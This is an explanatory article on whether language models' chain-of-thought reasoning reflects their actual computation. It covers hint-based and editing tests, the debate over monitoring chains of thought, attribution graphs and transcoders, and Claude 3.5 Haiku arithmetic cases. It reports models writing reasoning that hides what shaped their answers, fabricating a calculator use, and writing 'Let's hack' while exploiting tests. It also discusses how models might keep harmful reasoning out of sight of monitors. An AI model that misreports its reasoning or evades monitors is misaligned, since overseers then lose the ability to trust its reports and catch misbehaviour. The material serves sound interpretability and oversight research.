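# Telling faithful from unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning by a model's internal features

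## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

A large language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. This often improves the answer, especially in mathematics, and gives the people who use or supervise the model something to read. A chain of thought is usually called faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Much of the research on faithfulness concerns what "reflects" should mean and how to check for it.

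*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm for the third side, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may write the same derivation up to the last step but answer 32 cm. That number came from the prompt, but the derivation doesn't mention the false line, so a hurried reader would think the derivation produced the answer.

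### Report and working memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In each run, called a forward pass, the network takes the text so far, processes it through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A 200-token chain of thought therefore takes 200 forward passes, and the input to each pass includes all the reasoning written before it.

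Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* what this means for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a later layer can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next pass takes as input. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take without writing anything down, and any longer sequence has to go through the text at some point. In the triangle exercise, the written "13" can serve this purpose, with one pass producing it and a later pass using it in the sum.

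A chain of thought can thus be a report for the reader, a working memory for the model, or both. A short calculation may fit inside a single forward pass, in which case the written steps serve only as a report. The text could also, in principle, serve only as memory, with tokens carrying information in a code that no reader understands. Korbak and colleagues think present models mostly do not do this, because training on human writing leaves them with a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary meaning. The model's memory also includes numbers that the network computed at earlier positions, which later passes can use but which never appear in the text.

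### Three senses of "faithful"

Later work keeps citing the definition that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They added that the field had no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes, so researchers had devised their own tests. The tests used for chains of thought reflect at least three different ideas of faithfulness.

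*Dependence* means that changing or deleting the chain of thought changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a failure of dependence as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain of thought.

*Disclosure* means that the text mentions every decisive influence on the answer. An influence is decisive if the answer would have been different without it. The triangle solution that ends in 32 cm omits at least one decisive influence.

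*Correspondence* means that the steps in the text match the steps inside the network. If the written steps are to square 5 and 12 and add the results, then the network should have computed 25, 144 and 169 internally, and its later stages should have used those values. Barez and colleagues ask for a match at this level, but they accept a simplified account if it gets the causally important parts and their relations right.

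It is easy to assume that a text with one of these properties has the others. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found dependence without disclosure. They gave three fairly small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint in front, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and looked at reasoning that did not mention the hint. Then they swapped the pieces around. Let $x$ be the plain question, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted option. The effect that travels through the text is the average of

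$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

in which the hint itself is absent from both terms. With the professor hint this effect differed reliably from zero for every model on every task, and it was often about as large as the direct effect of adding the hint while leaving the old reasoning in place. So the text helped to move the answer although it contained no mention of what had shaped it.

Disclosure can also occur without dependence. A model could write "the professor suggests B, so I will go with B" when it would have answered B without writing anything. Correspondence can occur without dependence too. A model might solve a two-step problem inside one forward pass and then write out the same two steps, in which case the description is accurate but deleting it would not change the answer. Dependence can also occur without correspondence. A model may recall that 24 ÷ 3 is 8 as a memorised fact,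 write that it counted how many times 3 goes into 24, and use the written 8 in its next step. The final answer then depends on text that misdescribes where the 8 came from.

Faithfulness is different from correctness. Barez and colleagues describe solutions in which a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, uses 13 a few lines later without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The text leaves out whatever corrected the error. A chain of thought can also be faithful while setting out a bad method, if the model really used that method. Barez and colleagues list logical soundness among their criteria but concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.

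Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst combination. They conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. The same objection applies to a text monitor, a second language model that judges the reasoning from its text alone. It can detect whether a hint appears in the text, but it has no access to the computation.

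Faithfulness is different from honesty, which concerns whether a speaker asserts what it believes to be true. People sometimes give wrong reasons for their own choices while sincerely believing them. Similarly, an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expected strict faithfulness to be a "unicorn" that no method would ever deliver, because any explanation is an approximation. They asked researchers to assess instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and kind of input. Experiments in 2023 supported this advice by showing how much faithfulness varies from task to task.

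### Testing from the outside

Early experiments treated the model as a closed box. They changed what went in and looked at what came out.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions with answers, reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B, and then asked a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place, and when it was wrong they still wrote detailed reasons for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. The design is clever because the experimenters planted the influence themselves and so knew one thing that a complete account would have to include. Later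 studies put a suggested answer directly into the prompt, and newer models still often left it out of their reasoning.

An adversarial prompt shows that unfaithful reasoning can occur, but not how common it is on ordinary questions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied ordinary questions and mainly tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, on average four sentences long. Then they edited the chains and asked for the answer again. This works because a model that restarts from edited text cannot distinguish it from its own, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a popular account from a Canadian AI institute, points out.

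One experiment cut the chain after each sentence, starting with an empty chain. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence and the tested model continued from there. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the tested model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

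The two right-hand columns of the table summarize these experiments. A score of 0 would mean that the model always gave its original answer, wherever the cut or the mistake fell. Higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text.

| Task (Lanham and colleagues) | Accuracy without reasoning, % | Accuracy with reasoning, % | Dependence, cut text | Dependence, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
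| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
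| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How much the answer depended on the reasoning did not closely match how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA ranked second in dependence, yet reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point.

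Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests of why the written reasoning helps. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gives the model the extra forward passes without the words, and accuracy did not rise. They also had a model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the benefit coming from information encoded in the phrasing. The result with dots may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler text did help, particularly after training designed to make it useful.

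Dependence on the written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems with two to sixteen numbers, dependence fell as the model grew and as the problems got easier. This suggests that a model relies on the written reasoning when it cannot solve the problem without it.

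### What a changed answer leaves open

A changed answer shows that something in the edited text mattered, but not what the model computed. When the altered 20% led to a different choice in the television question, the model may have multiplied the two percentages, or it may have chosen an option that looked compatible with the figures. Either would count as dependence. Barez and colleagues add that an edit can produce text the model would hardly ever write itself, so that the answer changes because the input is strange.

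An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Networks often have several internal routes to the same result, and when an experimenter blocks one, another can take over, so a written step that normally contributes can appear to have no effect. Tests on the chain as a whole also don't show which steps the answer depends on. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) aims to identify them.

The tests also disagree with one another. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the disclosure test (the hint changed the answer, but the text did not mention it) and replaced each with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so those chains of thought counted as faithful when judged by whether the answer depended on them. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of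 31%, but the result held when they kept only texts without any hint-related words.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many supposedly unfaithful texts are merely incomplete, since a few sentences can't fully describe a computation spread over thousands of components. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, at least for the critical causes. This disagreement is partly about the definition of "faithfulness", but it has practical consequences, because a single "faithfulness rate" means little unless readers know which sense the researchers measured and how. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) recommends that researchers publish a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, to show how much the rate depends on the strictness of the automatic classifier.

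### Should anyone treat the text as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought text should not be taken as a view of a model's workings unless somebody has checked it by other means. One of their reasons is that a transformer handles many things in parallel, while a step-by-step narrative can follow at most one of those routes. They also worry about how people use the text. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning by how heavily each relied on it as a view of the model's workings. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

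These percentages deserve some caution because the subgroups are small and a language model sorted the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues also reported 24.4% in an earlier version that used a different sorting procedure. Even without a precise figure, the assumption is worth raising, because a couple of hundred papers rely on it without checking it, and some of those papers are about diagnosing patients.

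Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, argue for reading the chain of thought anyway. They want automated monitors to read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. This can work even when the text leaves out a great deal. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which is enough for a monitor to flag them.

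Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such signs. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory, so some of the relevant reasoning has to pass through it. On easier tasks, models merely tend to think out loud, which is a weaker reason because training could remove the habit. They admit that nobody knows how much of the success so far is due to need and how much to habit. They also list other weaknesses. A model may write out harmless reasoning while the harmful part stays inside the network. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write such reasoning without changing what it does. New architectures may do their long reasoning without words.

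The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. An explanation needs both disclosure and correspondence. Monitoring requires less, provided the dangerous part of the reasoning is too long for the model to do without writing it down. Barez and colleagues accept monitoring as a legitimate use and grant that on complex tasks the text may be part of the computation. Nobody has settled whether the worst behaviour requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it likely for plans that involve evading detection, but they call the general question open. A benign-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of anything on a task the model could do without one.

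### The vocabulary of looking inside

Lanham and colleagues said the main limitation of their study was that they had no separate way to see the model's internal reasoning, and so nothing to compare the text with. Researchers who try to make that comparison share a few terms.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes during a forward pass. They change with every prompt, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. The *residual stream* is a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers can therefore inspect the stream at any depth to see what has built up, or look at what a single layer is about to add. Zaman and Srivastava did this with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words the network would favour if it stopped there. They found hint-related words ranked near the top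 at points where the written reasoning contained no trace of the hint, such as the start of numbered steps.

A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as "a number close to 60". Single numbers in the stream rarely have such a clear meaning, because networks store many concepts in overlapping form. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that separates these concepts. It learns to represent the activations as a few active features from a very large set, and to reconstruct the original activations from them. Allowing only a few features at a time makes each one more likely to stand for something a person can name. The name is still an interpretation, based on the texts that activate the feature. Researchers can then build an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

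A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as the option the model is going to choose. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers often score probes and other detectors by *AUC*, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC alone doesn't determine how many false alarms to expect in practice, because that also depends on where the threshold is set and how rare the positives are.

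An *intervention* suppresses, adds or replaces a feature in a model's activations to see how the output changes. Researchers use interventions to test whether information present in the activations affects the output, although Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can disturb more than its target, and that the most fine-grained methods scale poorly to large models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Some of the concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

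## How a model's calculation is traced through its features

Suppressing a concept inside a model can show that the answer depended on it, but not where the concept came from or how it influenced the answer. Checking a written derivation step by step requires that information too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describe a method they developed for obtaining it. The method produces attribution graphs, in which the nodes are mostly features and the arrows between them are called edges. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

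### Replacing part of the network

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. Individual neurons, like individual numbers in the residual stream, rarely have a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turned some features into others. A transcoder can show this, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input using only a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found their features at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

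Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At each layer $\ell$, an encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ into a list of feature activations:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and passes on the rest unchanged. Decoder matrices then turn the activations into a prediction of the MLP's output:

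$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the real output, and penalises the transcoder for having many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

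Models often repeat the same information across several layers, so it helps to let one feature write to many layers. When the research model had to name the country that goes with Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders merged them into features at the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues next replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions and run the network. They tested this *replacement model* after removing the easiest prompts from the test set. For the research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the remaining prompts. That isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they build a *local* replacement model. They run the original, record the difference between each prediction and the real MLP output, and add it back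 as a constant error term. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt.

Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. Attention patterns determine how much each position draws from earlier ones, and normalisation factors rescale the residual stream. With both fixed, only additions and multiplications by constants lie between one feature and the next, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to a later feature's input.

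### Computing an edge

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each output token has a *logit*, a score that the model converts into a probability. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

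- $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is its contribution to the target per unit of activation.
- $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions.
- $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that one unit of the source feature adds to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The $T$ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
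- $J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It gives the change in the stream at the target's position and layer for a small change at the source's position and layer $\ell$, with attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs frozen.
- $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction in the stream to which the target feature responds.
- The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target, because a cross-layer feature can write at each of them.

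The Jacobian adds up all the routes information can take between the two points. At each layer, the information either stays at its current position or is carried to a later one by an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders for models that process images as well as text. With these transcoders, the sum over layers reduces to one decoder vector.

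All the edges into a feature sum to its *pre-activation*, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. The edges therefore fully account for the feature's activity in the local replacement model.

### A small example

Suppose a model is given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature and a "say a capital" feature both feed a "say Austin" feature, which has a threshold of 2.5. The numbers in this example are invented.

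| Source | Activation | Weight per unit | Edge | Edge with "Texas" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pre-activation of "say Austin" | | | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The total input to "say Austin" is 3.5, which is above its threshold, so its activation is also 3.5. Setting "Texas" to zero removes 57% of that input. The remaining 1.5 is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero. An edge weight is the source's share of the target's input on one prompt, and suppressing the source can have a larger or smaller effect than that share.

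If the "say Austin" feature adds 0.6 to the logit for "Austin" per unit of activation, the replacement model predicts that lowering the feature's activation by 3.5 will lower the logit by 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1. In the original model, the logit might fall by 2.1, or by only 0.4 because later layers make up for the loss, and the graph can't show which.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over routes of any length, is

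$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $N$ covers direct routes, $N^2$ covers routes with two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand to get graphs that a person could read, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used 95% for the edges instead.

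Pruning loses part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from identified nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, default pruning kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, while milder pruning kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

The researchers then merge features that play the same role on the prompt. When the research model abbreviated the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so the researchers combined the three features into a *supernode*. They did this by hand, after finding that automatic clustering could not produce all the groups they needed.

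### What an intervention adds

An edge exactly describes an effect in the local replacement model, but the original model may work differently. The next step is to change the features in the original model and check whether the predicted effects occur.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". Their graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is the better test because general damage to the network would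 be unlikely to produce California's capital.

Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic, however. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, let the model run normally from there, and keep its attention patterns frozen throughout. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. If the experimenter suppresses A, B falls almost entirely because of the arithmetic that produced the edge between them. The experiment tests the graph by showing whether C and the word's probability also fall. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

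Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate comparison, the original model and the local replacement model responded similarly to changes one layer later, but their responses diverged quickly over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative values because zero had too little effect, and they usually reported the layer at which an intervention worked best. This evidence is good enough to show that a "Texas" step contributed to the answer, but too imprecise to support a figure such as 57% for its contribution.

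### When the substitute works differently

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently from the MLP. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a simple network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for that point, although the network treated it like any other. Training the transcoder to also match the network's derivatives largely removed the false feature, but Olah presents this as a preliminary result on a toy problem.

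*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure that is more directly relevant to chains of thought. The paper tests a cross-layer transcoder on a hand-built two-layer network. The network's first layer computes whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final result, so the explanation omitted the intermediate step.

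The longer version on LessWrong attributes this to the penalty on active features. Once a feature is active, letting it write to one more layer adds very little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature at a later layer adds more. In graphs for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread evenly across layers with single-layer ones. The post calls this indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model. A commenter objected that one of the post's case studies might only show that a particular transcoder missed a particular feature.

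The Dallas experiment shows that cross-layer transcoders don't always skip intermediate steps. But when they do, multi-step reasoning looks like recall in the graph, and someone comparing the graph with the text could mistake an accurate chain of thought for an unfaithful one. So finding a step and confirming it with a swap is much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

### What the graph leaves out

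Error terms are another reason for caution about missing steps. They stand for computation that the transcoder failed to capture, and the graph doesn't show what produced them. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. If a chain of thought describes a calculation that doesn't appear in the graph, the model may still have done it in the computation that the error terms stand for.

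Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model took it from there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to the "B" in the prompt but did not explain how the model had picked out the right option. This omission could be decisive in the many faithfulness experiments that use multiple-choice questions with a hint, because an edge from "B" to the answer is consistent both with the model knowing the date and with it following the hint.

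Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly repaired this. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from the streams at the position that receives information (the query) and the one that supplies it (the key). Once the streams are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

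Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is one of the head's matrices. The largest terms show which features most increased the head's attention to the key position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge.

On the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Weakening these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model answered yes, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had first computed the sum. Instead, certain heads responded to the match between 5 and features for numbers spaced 5 apart. If the model had written that it added the numbers and compared the results, that explanation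 would probably have been false.

For this repair, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in place of transcoders, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear and may be harder to interpret. Error terms also hid much of where the "correct answer" features came from. The scores alone do not explain why a head attended to one position over others, since positions compete for its attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for studying the heads themselves.

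A graph normally shows only active features, but a feature's absence can matter just as much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the default graph has no node for them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, a researcher may not know which of the millions of inactive features to look for.

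Each graph also covers just one output token on one prompt. In the triangle exercise, a graph for the final "30" could show that the model used the "13" in its text. To explain how the model got 13, a researcher would need another graph for the point where it wrote that number. A long chain of thought contains hundreds of such points, and the graphs get larger as the text gets longer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. These cases can establish that a kind of reasoning occurs, but counting the faithful and unfaithful ones would not give an estimate of how often a model's reasoning is faithful.

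### Building graphs with less manual work

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs themselves. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes and displays graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. The library is also available through Neuronpedia, a website where users can trace a prompt without writing code. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced open cross-layer transcoders and code for training them, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for this. Training these transcoders for larger models still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with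 9 billion.

Grouping features by hand is slow and makes it hard to compare many graphs, which classifiers built on those graphs have to do. *ADAG* (2026) groups features automatically by what activates them and how they affect the output, and puts features with opposite effects in separate groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features first, assigns the rest in batches and then revises the result. Its instructions are to separate features that represent a concept from features that make the traced model say the word, and to leave weakly related features ungrouped.

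Feature names can still be wrong, whoever assigns them. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes even with addition, where they could later check a feature against every pair of numbers up to 99. From examples of text, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. That feature belongs to an intermediate step rather than the result, and a comparison with written reasoning depends on telling the two apart.

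## Three arithmetic answers: calculated, guessed and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with what it computed on three short arithmetic problems. They judged one chain of thought faithful and two unfaithful, based mainly on whether the written steps matched the internal ones.

### Three prompts that lead to an 8

All three problems use *floor*, which rounds a number down to the nearest whole number. For the square-root problem, the researchers asked Claude for floor(5*(sqrt(0.64))) and added a hint: "I worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure." For the two cosine problems, they asked for floor(5*cos(23423)), once with the same hint and once without it. They ended every prompt by telling Claude to think step by step but be brief.

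| | Square root | Cosine without a hint | Cosine with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer suggested by the user | 4 | none | 4 |
| Key value in Claude's text | sqrt(0.64) = 0.8 | cos(23423) ≈ −0.8939 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 |
| Five times that value | 4 | −4.4695 | 4 |
| Claude's final answer | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which is why the correct answer to both cosine problems is 3.

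In each reply, the digit after the decimal point is an 8, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude arrived at it. Finding that digit is the hard part of the problem, because Claude then only has to multiply by five and round down.

The 8 is also a good digit to trace because it doesn't occur in any of the prompts. Unlike the "B" in the question about the Second World War, it can't be traced straight back to the same symbol, so the graph could show how the network turned other numbers into an 8.

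### From 64 to 8

On the square-root problem, Claude wrote that sqrt(0.64) = 0.8, that 5 * 0.8 = 4 and that floor(4) = 4. It then told the user that the hand calculation was correct.

The graph for the 8 starts from features for "64" and for the square-root function. These lead to features for carrying out a square root, then to a "sqrt(64) → 8" feature, and then to features that make the model say 8. This matches the model's written reasoning, which also gets the 8 from the square root.

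The match isn't exact, because the text takes the root of 0.64 and the network took the root of 64. Claude had already written "0." by then, so only the digit was missing. The graph doesn't explain how the model placed the decimal point; explaining that would require another graph for an earlier token. It doesn't matter much whether the network calculated the root of 64 or recalled it, since the text only states the result. Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account if it gets the important causes right, and this step meets that standard.

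A more detailed text might have been unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation misdescribed this computation, which the line "36 + 59 = 95" would have summarized fairly.

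### A cosine with no visible calculation

On the cosine problem without a hint, Claude noted that 23423 is a large number of radians and that a cosine lies between −1 and 1. It then wrote "Using a calculator, cos(23423) ≈ -0.8939", multiplied by five and rounded down to −5.

Claude had no calculator, so that statement is false regardless of the graph. The graph is needed to tell whether the network did its own calculation but described it wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of such a calculation. In their simplified graph, the features behind the 8 represent little more than a zero and a number of the form "0.x". They concluded that the model seemed to be guessing.

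They call this "bullshitting", a term the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speaking without regard for the truth. "Fabricated calculation" is a safer name because it describes the text without assuming anything about the model's attitude to truth, which an attribution graph can't reveal.

The researchers add that the model may have done something they could not see. For example, it might have learned that cosines are often close to 1 or −1. If an angle $\theta$ is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, then

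$$P(|\cos\theta| \ge 0.8) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(0.8) \approx 0.41$$

so about 41% of cosines have an 8 or a 9 after the decimal point (ignoring the rare exact 1), although those two digits cover only a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. A model that had picked up this pattern would favour 8 and 9 for any large angle. That would make its guess a little better, but it still wouldn't be a calculation of this particular cosine, which is what the text reports.

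The graph also accounts only for the 8. The minus sign matters more to the final answer, because without it, 0.8939 would have led to 4 instead of −5.

### From the suggested 4 back to 0.8

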